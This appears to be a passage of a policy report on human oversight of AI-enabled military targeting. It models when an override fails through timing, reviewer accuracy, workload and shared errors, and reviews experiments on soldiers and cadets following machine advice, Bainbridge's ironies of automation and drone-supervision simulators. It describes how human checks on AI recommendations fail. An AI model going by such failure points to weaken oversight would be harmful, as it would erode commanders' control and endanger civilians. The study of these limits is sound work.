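At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is an expert judgment, not a count of failed overrides. Statutes, directives and audits can show what armed forces require of their people and software, but not whether an operator with a minute to spare checks the second source or whether an abort order arrives in time.

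## Models of when an override can work

An override can fail because it comes too late, because it stops the wrong actions, or because there are too many recommendations for anyone to check. A short calculation models each failure. Inputs without a cited source are invented, so the results show how the quantities depend on each other, not how well any real crew performs.

### Time before the point of no return

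To abort an action, someone has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and transmit the instruction. The abort works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time left before the point of no return.

In the example of the drone near a base, the crew has 18 seconds to abort the interception after the friendly reply arrives. Suppose the crew takes 5 seconds to notice the reply, 8 to establish that it comes from the target, 3 to decide, and 4 to get the instruction to the interceptor. The total is 20 seconds, so the abort fails even though the crew made the right decision. A radio link that took 1 second instead of 4 would cut the total to 17 seconds, and the abort would succeed.

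The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) apply a similar test to reactor operators. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, divides an operator's action into detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, and adds coordination where several teams take part. Analysts then estimate ranges for the time required and the time available, and calculate how often the time required exceeds the time available.

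Ranges matter because a few crews take far longer than most, so the median alone can make an override look much more reliable than it is. The NRC therefore recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases. Suppose the median drone crew needs 14 seconds, and the spread on the logarithmic scale is 0.4. About 26 percent of crews would still miss the 18-second deadline. If the crews that are in time make the wrong decision in 10 percent of cases, the override succeeds with probability 0.74 × 0.90, or about 67 percent.

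The NRC assumes that a crew can correct its own mistake only if there is a way to undo it, a cue that reveals it, at least one person responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time to act after the cue appears. An abort button meets only the first of these conditions.

### Accuracy of the human check

A crew with plenty of time can still misjudge which recommendations to reject. Let *a* be the probability that the machine's recommendation is right, *d* the probability that the human rejects a wrong one, and *f* the probability that the human rejects a right one. For simplicity, every recommendation is to attack something, and rejecting it means no attack.

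Without the human, the share of errors is 1 − *a*. With the human, the errors are the wrong recommendations that the human accepts, (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*), plus the right ones that the human rejects, *af*. The human improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *af* < 1 − *a*,

which simplifies to

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the human must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 99 percent, the human must be more than 99 times as likely, because right recommendations are so common that even rare needless rejections can outnumber the errors caught.

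If a machine makes 1,000 attack recommendations with *a* = 0.9, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, the human stops 50 of the 100 wrong attacks and blocks 45 of the 900 right ones. This leaves 95 errors, compared with 100 without the override. If the machine's accuracy improves to 99 percent while *d* and *f* stay the same, the human stops 5 of the 10 wrong attacks and blocks about 50 of the 990 right ones. The override then raises the total from 10 errors to about 55.

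This count treats a wrongful attack and a wrongly blocked one as equally bad. If a wrongful attack counts *k* times as much, the condition loosens to

*d*/*f* > *a*/(*k*(1 − *a*)).

With *k* = 10, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.9 for the 90 percent machine and from 99 to 9.9 for the 99 percent machine. A ratio below 1 means that even a reviewer who rejected recommendations at random would reduce the harm. For the 90 percent machine, refusing every attack would therefore do less harm than approving every attack.

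The weight also determines how suspicious a reviewer should be. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, or picking out a faint signal from noise. A reviewer who rejects advice more readily catches more wrong advice but also rejects more right advice. The three reviewers in the middle rows of this table are equally good at telling right from wrong advice and differ only in how readily they reject advice. The machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases.

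| Reviewer | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Wrongful attacks | Wrongly blocked attacks | Total errors | Total with *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Trusting | 31% | 1.6% | 69 | 14 | 83 | 704 |
| As in the example above | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 | 545 |
| Suspicious | 69% | 12.6% | 31 | 113 | 144 | 423 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

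The suspicious reviewer makes the most errors of the three but does the least harm when *k* is 10. An army therefore has to decide how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed one before it can tell its reviewers how suspicious to be. The value of *k* will vary with the mission. It could be close to 1 for an interception, because aborting by mistake may let an armed drone reach the base, while a planned strike on a building in a town would justify a far higher value.

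*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed formula in which people judge a case themselves before they see the AI's answer. To reject wrong advice, a person must get the case right alone and stick to that judgment. Suppose someone is right alone 80 percent of the time, keeps a correct view against wrong advice 75 percent of the time, and gives up a wrong view for right advice half the time. Then *d*, the chance of rejecting wrong advice, is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and *f*, the chance of rejecting right advice, is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The ratio is only 6, so even this fairly competent person lowers accuracy from the machine's 90 percent to 87 percent. Real teams can lose more. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people with advice from a 90 percent accurate model reached 76 percent.

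### Workload

Reviewers who have less time for each case will catch fewer errors. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' total time. Twenty reviewers who each work 480 minutes can spend 9.6 minutes per case on 1,000 cases, or 58 seconds per case on 10,000. The smaller caseload is realistic, since CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

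Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a formula for what the lost minutes cost. The probability that an error remains after *r* minutes of review is

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*κr*),

where *p*₀ is the error rate without review, *p*∞ is the rate that no amount of review can get below, and *κ* is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute catches less than the one before. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases, 3 percent would escape any review, and *κ* is 0.3 per minute. With 9.6 minutes per case, the reviewers catch 66 percent of the errors and 34 wrongful attacks go ahead. With 58 seconds, they catch about 18 percent and 825 go ahead. Ten times as many cases lead to 24 times as many wrongful attacks.

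The shorter review can also make the human check add more errors than it removes. If the reviewers reject 5 percent of right recommendations at either pace, *d*/*f* falls from about 13 to 3.5, below the 9 required when the machine is right 90 percent of the time. The same 20 people would then reduce total errors when reviewing 1,000 cases but increase them when reviewing 10,000.

Average times also do not show how long cases wait in a queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, cases arrive at random, and the waiting time depends on the factor *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity in use. The factor is 4 when the team is busy 80 percent of the time and 19 at 95 percent. If a target is about to move, waiting leaves less time to notice a mistake. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy reviewer who wants to keep work moving will rationally check only the riskier items and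 spend less time on those. Their model is of office work, where a missed error has to be repaired later. A wrongful strike may never create more work for the cell that approved it, in which case efficiency would give the cell even less reason to slow down.

Naito calls his constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but he cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, including more invalid ones.

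Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. His argument is about institutions that must accept whatever outsiders submit, whereas an army planning air strikes can limit how many targets its own software proposes. If a proper review takes five minutes, the 20 reviewers can handle 1,920 cases in a shift, and a commander could set that as the cap. An air-defence crew cannot set such a cap, because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive.

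### Errors that human and machine share

More time and more reviewers do not help catch errors that come from bad information the reviewers share with the machine. Suppose that of 100 wrong recommendations, 60 come from software misreading a picture and 40 from an outdated map that also feeds the reviewer's second screen. The reviewer catches 50 of the misread pictures and none of the map errors. Overall *d* is still 0.5, but a test that used only misread pictures would give 0.83. With twice the review time, the reviewer could catch at most 10 more. Catching the other 40 requires a source that does not depend on the map.

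Medicine has the same problem. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that two AI models can both be 90 percent accurate while one fails on the same cases as doctors and the other catches doctors' mistakes. In their example, a clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and a model in 7.5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong together in 0.71 percent of cases, but the example puts the overlap at 1.5 percent, about twice as high. They want hospitals to measure this overlap on their own cases before adopting a model, by recording the clinician's judgment before the clinician sees the model's. An army could do the same with past targets whose true nature it has since established.

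Errors can coincide even without a common source. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. According to Amoei and colleagues, the experiment ran one million tests on each of 27 versions, and the versions failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, a truck under a camouflage net may be as ambiguous to an analyst as to an image classifier.

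Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first in only 47 percent of cases.

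That weakness matters more for attacks than for an average score. Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure scored 10.4 points higher in the 77 percent of cases where the AI was right and 11.9 points lower where it was wrong. On those averages, the advantage would disappear if accepting a wrong answer counted about three times as much as rejecting a right one. The procedure also needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, which is a lot of extra work for a cell already short of time.

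The two judges also become less independent when one sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of sampled cases when it answered second, against 3 percent when it answered first. If an analyst asks a language model to confirm a suspected command post, the model may therefore do little more than repeat the suspicion. The model's influence on people is also a problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers significantly helped people only on questions the model had got right.

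### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

These calculations treat the human's speed and accuracy as fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation reduces both. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation. Yet manual skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act without that knowledge. She also worried that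 the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because they can copy down numbers without taking in what they mean.

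Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen, because designers installed it to decide faster and use more information than a human can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, extends the objection to general-purpose AI, arguing that to find an error in the system's analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. If so, a thorough check uses up most of the time that the software saved. However, the claim is too strong for some errors. A lawyer can see that a hospital lies inside a bomb's blast radius without repeating the analysis that selected the target. But deciding whether intercepted conversations show that a building is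 a command post may mean reading them all again.

The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well. For failures that develop within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response. She held that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. By that standard, the interceptor in the drone example should turn away automatically after a friendly reply, unless the risk of an enemy imitating that reply is worse.

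Bainbridge did not measure how often overrides fail, and the studies she cited are mixed. In one set of results, people controlled a simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, operators overrode the computer much more often when their workload was heavy, the opposite of what Bartolucci and Vivo's model would suggest. Bainbridge's argument also only partly fits decision support. Someone who reviews hundreds of targets a day is not watching an idle display, but gets no practice in finding targets without the software and would need that skill if the software failed.

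### A simulation of human-AI co-learning

Some researchers expect practice with a machine to improve operators' skills rather than erode them. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an operator and an AI system that learn from each other while they assess whether a strike's expected civilian harm is proportionate. In its hypothetical case, a cyberattack would shut down a coastal city's air-defence network for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping control.

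Equations track six quantities through a one-hour planning window. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values: 0.50 for the operator's expertise, 0.40 for the AI's competence, 0.25 for shared situation awareness, 0.40 for trust, 0.20 for the AI's authority, and 0.30 for the operator's mental workload. They set uncertainty about the environment at 0.35. In the equations, for example, good explanations from the AI raise the operator's expertise, and the operator's feedback raises the AI's competence.

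For the first 30 minutes, both sides learn, trust improves, and the strike's proportionality score stays slightly positive. Trust then collapses faster than human oversight can reduce the AI's authority in an orderly way, so that authority drops abruptly. The calculated military advantage turns negative, and the estimated civilian harm stays high. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 percent of the hour, which Maathuis and Cools treat as a reason to delay, abort or replan the strike.

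The 44 percent figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, authority changes at the rate 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty. At the starting values, the rate is 0.18, so the AI gains authority from the beginning. If the weight on uncertainty were 0.75, the starting rate would be 0.005, and the AI would gain almost no authority at first. The paper reports no runs with other weights or starting values, and no people took part in the study.

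The fall in military advantage is also partly built in, because the model ties that advantage to the AI's authority. In a real operation, shutting down an air-defence network is worth the same to the pilots whether a person or a program did the planning. Under Article 57, an attack is judged by the harm and advantage the attackers could expect when they decided, not by the share of an hour in which a score was positive. Maathuis and Cools count it as a success that the model reproduces expected military doctrine, such as giving the AI less authority when uncertainty rises, but they wrote that rule into the equations. The simulation does suggest that a team may lose trust in its software faster than it can take the work back, which an exercise could test with real crews.

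## Experiments and surveys on whether soldiers follow machine advice

The formulas for a useful override depend on how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Theory cannot supply these rates, but experiments can measure them because the researchers decide which advice is wrong. Until recently, very few researchers had run such experiments on soldiers. In the tests since 2024, soldiers and cadets mostly kept to their own judgment, and in the largest test they trusted a machine less than a human source. These tests were short and calm, and a wrong answer put no one's life at risk.

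### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, designed the test that American cadets later took. They first gave it to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only urban adults.

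Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They then completed ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In the five easier rounds, the picture showed enough for a correct answer. In the five harder ones, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not fully check their answer.

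After each answer, participants received an identification from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then keep or change their answer. The message described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong, whether or not the adviser was described as extensively tested.

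Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They followed the extensively tested human most readily, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more readily than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect an AI still in training to make fewer mistakes than a human analyst in training. Participants also changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Military analysts often face these harder cases, where they have no simple guide for checking a recommendation.

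People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice rose from 20 percent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. But a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI was right half the time. The estimate for the top of the index is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

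### West Point cadets and wrong advice

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations. The 236 who completed the survey earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

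The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their answer when the advice was right ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

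The 516 and 1,592 trials include those with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The estimates in the last row are about twice as high because they come from a separate statistical model that uses only the trials with wrong advice. They are the better measure of how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Their 95 percent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

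The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret, because Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right. There were only two possible answers, so many participants had already given the right one, and the totals suggest that the count includes them. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. If the AI was right in half of those 516, cadets showed "aversion" in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89 percent. But they had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so most of the 229 probably agreed with the AI from the start.

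A rough calculation can separate agreement from rejection, on the assumptions that half the advice was wrong and that the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice.

| What the cadet did | 258 trials with wrong advice | 258 trials with right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Already had the same answer as the AI | 59 | 199 |
| Changed to the AI's answer | 20 | 29 |
| Kept a different answer | 179 | 30 |

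On these assumptions, cadets switched from a right answer to follow wrong advice in only 10 percent of cases (20 of 199), but switched from a wrong answer to follow right advice in about half (29 of 59). This suggests they could tell good advice from bad to a considerable degree. In another 59 trials in the table, the cadet and the AI independently made the same mistake. The study's measure of automation bias excludes these trials, but in a real attack nobody would have stopped those wrong recommendations.

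In total, these cadets would have rejected 69 percent of the wrong advice and 12 percent of the right advice, a ratio of about 6. With that ratio, their overrides would easily improve on the advice of a machine that is wrong half the time, but the ratio is less than the 9 needed to improve on one that is right 90 percent of the time. Time pressure probably made the cadets' first answers worse than they would be in practice, and that would lower the ratio further.

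It is unclear why the cadets did better than the civilians. The cadets were more skilled at the task. The civilians got 52 percent right in practice, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets also knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the background index against the civilians' 0.25. But the statistical model adjusts for both differences, and neither had a detectable effect of its own. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training is a likely cause but say they cannot prove it from this study.

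The dates also complicate the comparison, because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of using chatbots may well change how people respond to a message from "an AI".

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians barely responded to that description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. Responding this way is useful if the description is accurate, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was no more reliable. A supplier's exaggerated claim could mislead the same cadets.

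Horowitz said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The headline overstates the experiment, which compared two groups but trained neither.

### A replica targeting system in Israel

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied the approval of strikes. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed target intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. The experiments were designed to test whether people would defer to the AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and the unclear responsibility for its errors,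 according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he conducted with two other researchers. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, and the gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear that humans will rubber-stamp machine recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence, but he also stresses that his team's findings come from a single study with clear limitations.

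The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but weaker evidence that they trust the machine too little. Suppose human officers and a machine each propose 100 targets, 80 in each set are valid, and soldiers approve 95 of the officers' proposals and 90 of the machine's. The soldiers would show aversion to the machine relative to the officers, but would still approve at least 10 of its invalid targets.

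A lower approval rate for the machine may also be reasonable. A commander who can question an officer but not the software has good reason to want more certainty from the software before a strike that could kill many civilians, and wanting it would fit the duty to verify targets under Article 57. The lower rate would be algorithm aversion only if the machine's recommendations deserved as much confidence as the officer's.

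A gap of 2 percentage points and a gap of 20 would both count as aversion, but only the larger one would noticeably change how many targets a cell approves in a day.

Approval also varied from person to person. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the article's abstract, which mentions individual predispositions as one influence on trust. In a comment below the post, a reader who summarised the article's tables lists vengefulness towards the adversary, male gender and conservative politics among the factors associated with more approvals. If that is right, one shift could approve a recommendation that the next would reject, even with the same software and evidence.

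### Labels that Australian cadets ignored

Soldiers may also ignore the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each played a gunner with a remote weapon who had to protect colleagues 500 metres away. The gunner watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues. The gunner could fire by clicking a mouse, but was ordered to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent.

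Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. Other clips had no boxes or labels. Dobos and colleagues found that neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the share of correct decisions. They conclude that participants relied on their own eyes.

In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and participants made many more mistakes when it was a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they convert to about a 93 percent chance that cadets decided correctly when they saw a rifle in the sharper video, but only about a 29 percent chance when they saw a camera. Correctly labeling the camera could therefore have prevented many mistaken shootings, but it had no detectable effect.

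Dobos and colleagues suggest that some participants may have decided to ignore the labels entirely because they were told at the start that the labels could be inaccurate. This possibility limits the finding. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, a warning that makes people disregard right and wrong labels equally does not produce calibrated trust, because it protects them from the machine's errors but also deprives them of its help.

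### Explanations

Much of the hope for better oversight rests on "explainable AI", software that shows why it reached a recommendation. Shereshevsky reports that in the Israeli research, more detailed information removed the gap between the human source and the machine. According to the reader's summary under Schneier's post, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data with each strike scenario. The researchers conclude that such features reduce algorithm aversion and lead people to evaluate the machine's advice more thoughtfully.

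Explanations may close the gap merely by making reviewers more trusting, which is not necessarily an improvement. For example, a reviewer who approved 70 of 90 valid targets and 4 of 10 invalid ones without explanations might approve 85 of the valid targets and 7 of the invalid ones with them. Wrongful attacks would rise from 4 to 7 even though aversion had fallen.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from research on automation bias that designs reduce this bias best when they prompt users to assess the software's output critically and verify it independently. They warn that explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

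Explanations are also selective. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post who says he used to work with intelligence analysts, points out that an analyst may see some of the inputs to a recommendation without being able to tell whether the system has left others out. For example, three intercepted messages that identify a building as a command post would look convincing to an analyst who hadn't seen a fourth reporting that the post moved last week. To test for this, an experiment would have to include wrong recommendations with plausible but incomplete support, and count how many participants asked for more evidence.

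### Surveys of officers' trust

In surveys, soldiers say how far they would trust a system, but they do not use one. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers matter because future generals and admirals will come from their ranks. Lushenko received nearly 100 usable responses, according to his earlier account, Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. He calls them a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

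In a conjoint experiment, Lushenko had each officer read descriptions of nine imaginary AI technologies that the US Army might use in a large war against an equally strong opponent. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the system's purpose, its precision, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. Officers rated their trust in each technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1. Because the features varied at random, comparing the ratings isolates the effect of each feature on trust.

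| Feature of the imagined system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Moderate precision, the lowest on offer | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Large contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| Mixed control by human and machine | 0.68 |
| Use for collecting intelligence | 0.68 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |

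Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. Officers trusted a system less once it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. Full autonomy reduced trust most when the system carried out strikes. But officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with mixed control, so more human involvement did not always increase trust. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia had also adopted it.

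The findings on civilian harm are consistent with the Israeli experiments, but the description told the officers how many civilians the system killed, which no commander knows when approving a strike. A commander sees only an estimate, perhaps produced by the same software, and has to decide whether to believe it.

The survey also provides less evidence about advice than its title suggests. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about a technology for use in war. In the earlier account, he describes the same survey as being about partnering with machines on the battlefield. He expects officers to judge AI similarly at every level of war, but the survey does not test this. An officer who trusts a precise drone may still distrust a program that recommends a campaign plan.

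In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same kind of survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This contrasts with the careful behaviour of the West Point cadets, but the two groups did different tasks. The cadets identified aircraft, which tested whether they noticed errors, while the students judged whether winning was worth a higher error rate, which is a question of values.

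How much people say they trust AI does not always predict whether they follow its advice. The West Point cadets scored 0.61 on a scale of trust in AI and the matched civilians 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the statistical model, the trust score did not help to predict who would follow wrong advice. Answers to more specific questions matched the difference in behaviour more closely. Among the civilians, those who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were the larger group by 7 points.

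Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve the use of technologies they do not trust. They may do so because a superior has ordered it or because they have no other way to keep up. One respondent in the war college survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI is a big part of the future. That officer would count as a sceptic in a survey but might still approve every strike the system recommended.

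### Long shifts, orders and silent machines

The experiments were much easier than the work of a targeting cell. West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, and the Australian clips lasted about four minutes in total. Both were well under the half hour that, according to Bainbridge, people can stay attentive to a quiet display. Neither test can show how carefully someone examines a target at the end of a night shift, after nearly two hundred others.

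Mistakes were also unusually common. The AI in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy a system with that error rate. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, there is a 90 percent chance that ten recommendations in a row will all be correct, so users have little reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A soldier who has seen 500 good recommendations may therefore be less likely to catch the next bad one than a cadet who has seen five.

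Having to commit to their own answer before the AI gave its advice probably also helped the cadets, because it gave them something to defend. A user of the Maven Smart System usually sees the software's yellow box around a vehicle before forming any opinion about it. Kahn and colleagues' results may therefore understate how often people accept a wrong label that appears first. The Israeli experiments are more realistic in this respect, because participants saw the recommendation first and then judged it.

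None of these tests had a commander waiting for an answer. Reports of hasty approvals in Gaza describe a different setting, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes them to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. Kahn and colleagues accept that an army could cause overreliance by instructing personnel, in its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Even operators who can judge the algorithm's accuracy well would then make the same mistakes as those who trust it too readily. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with whole teams in a laboratory, since a survey of individuals cannot capture it.

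Participants may also have been more careful because they knew that researchers would examine their answers, as another reader of Schneier's post suspects. Real stakes could make soldiers more cautious than they are in a survey, especially when civilians are at risk. However, fatigue, orders and the volume of recommendations all favour quick approval, so the experiments are more likely to overstate than understate how well people check machine advice in a busy war.

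They also leave out omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. In the aircraft test, participants who received no advice could not revise their answer, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only errors in which people acted on wrong advice. The Israeli participants assessed intelligence about targets that the system or an analyst had already proposed. Someone who looks only at what the software has marked may never notice an ambulance it failed to mark. Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

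## What simulators, exercises and wargames show

The experiments on machine advice gave each person one decision at a time. Simulators and exercises are closer to the work of a command post, because people must divide their attention among several tasks while the situation changes. Researchers first used simulators to test whether one person could supervise several drones better in approval mode or veto mode, and the results of these small studies conflicted. The US Air Force's recent exercises mainly measure how quickly software produces usable plans. In the best-known wargames with language models, no human could overrule the model.

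### One person supervising several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) made one of the earliest comparisons of manual control, approval mode ("management by consent") and veto mode ("management by exception"). Participants searched for targets with one, two or four simulated vehicles. The software was always right in some runs and right 95 percent of the time in others. Approval mode had performance advantages over both veto mode and manual control.

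Three years later, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported a different result in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. They trained 12 people, nine of them serving or trainee officers, for 90 to 120 minutes. Each person then supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. Everyone completed one slow session and one fast one. Each group of three used a different version of the software.

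| Group | What the software did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and deadlines in a text table | The person |
| Timeline | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline | The person |
| Recommendation | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested which targets to delay | The person |
| Veto | Showed the timeline and gave up to 30 seconds' warning before arming or firing | The software, unless the person stopped it |

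Mitchell and colleagues compared people who fire for themselves with people who supervise automatic firing. They left out approval mode for firing because they considered it similar to the versions they tested, so the study is not quite a comparison of approval mode with veto mode.

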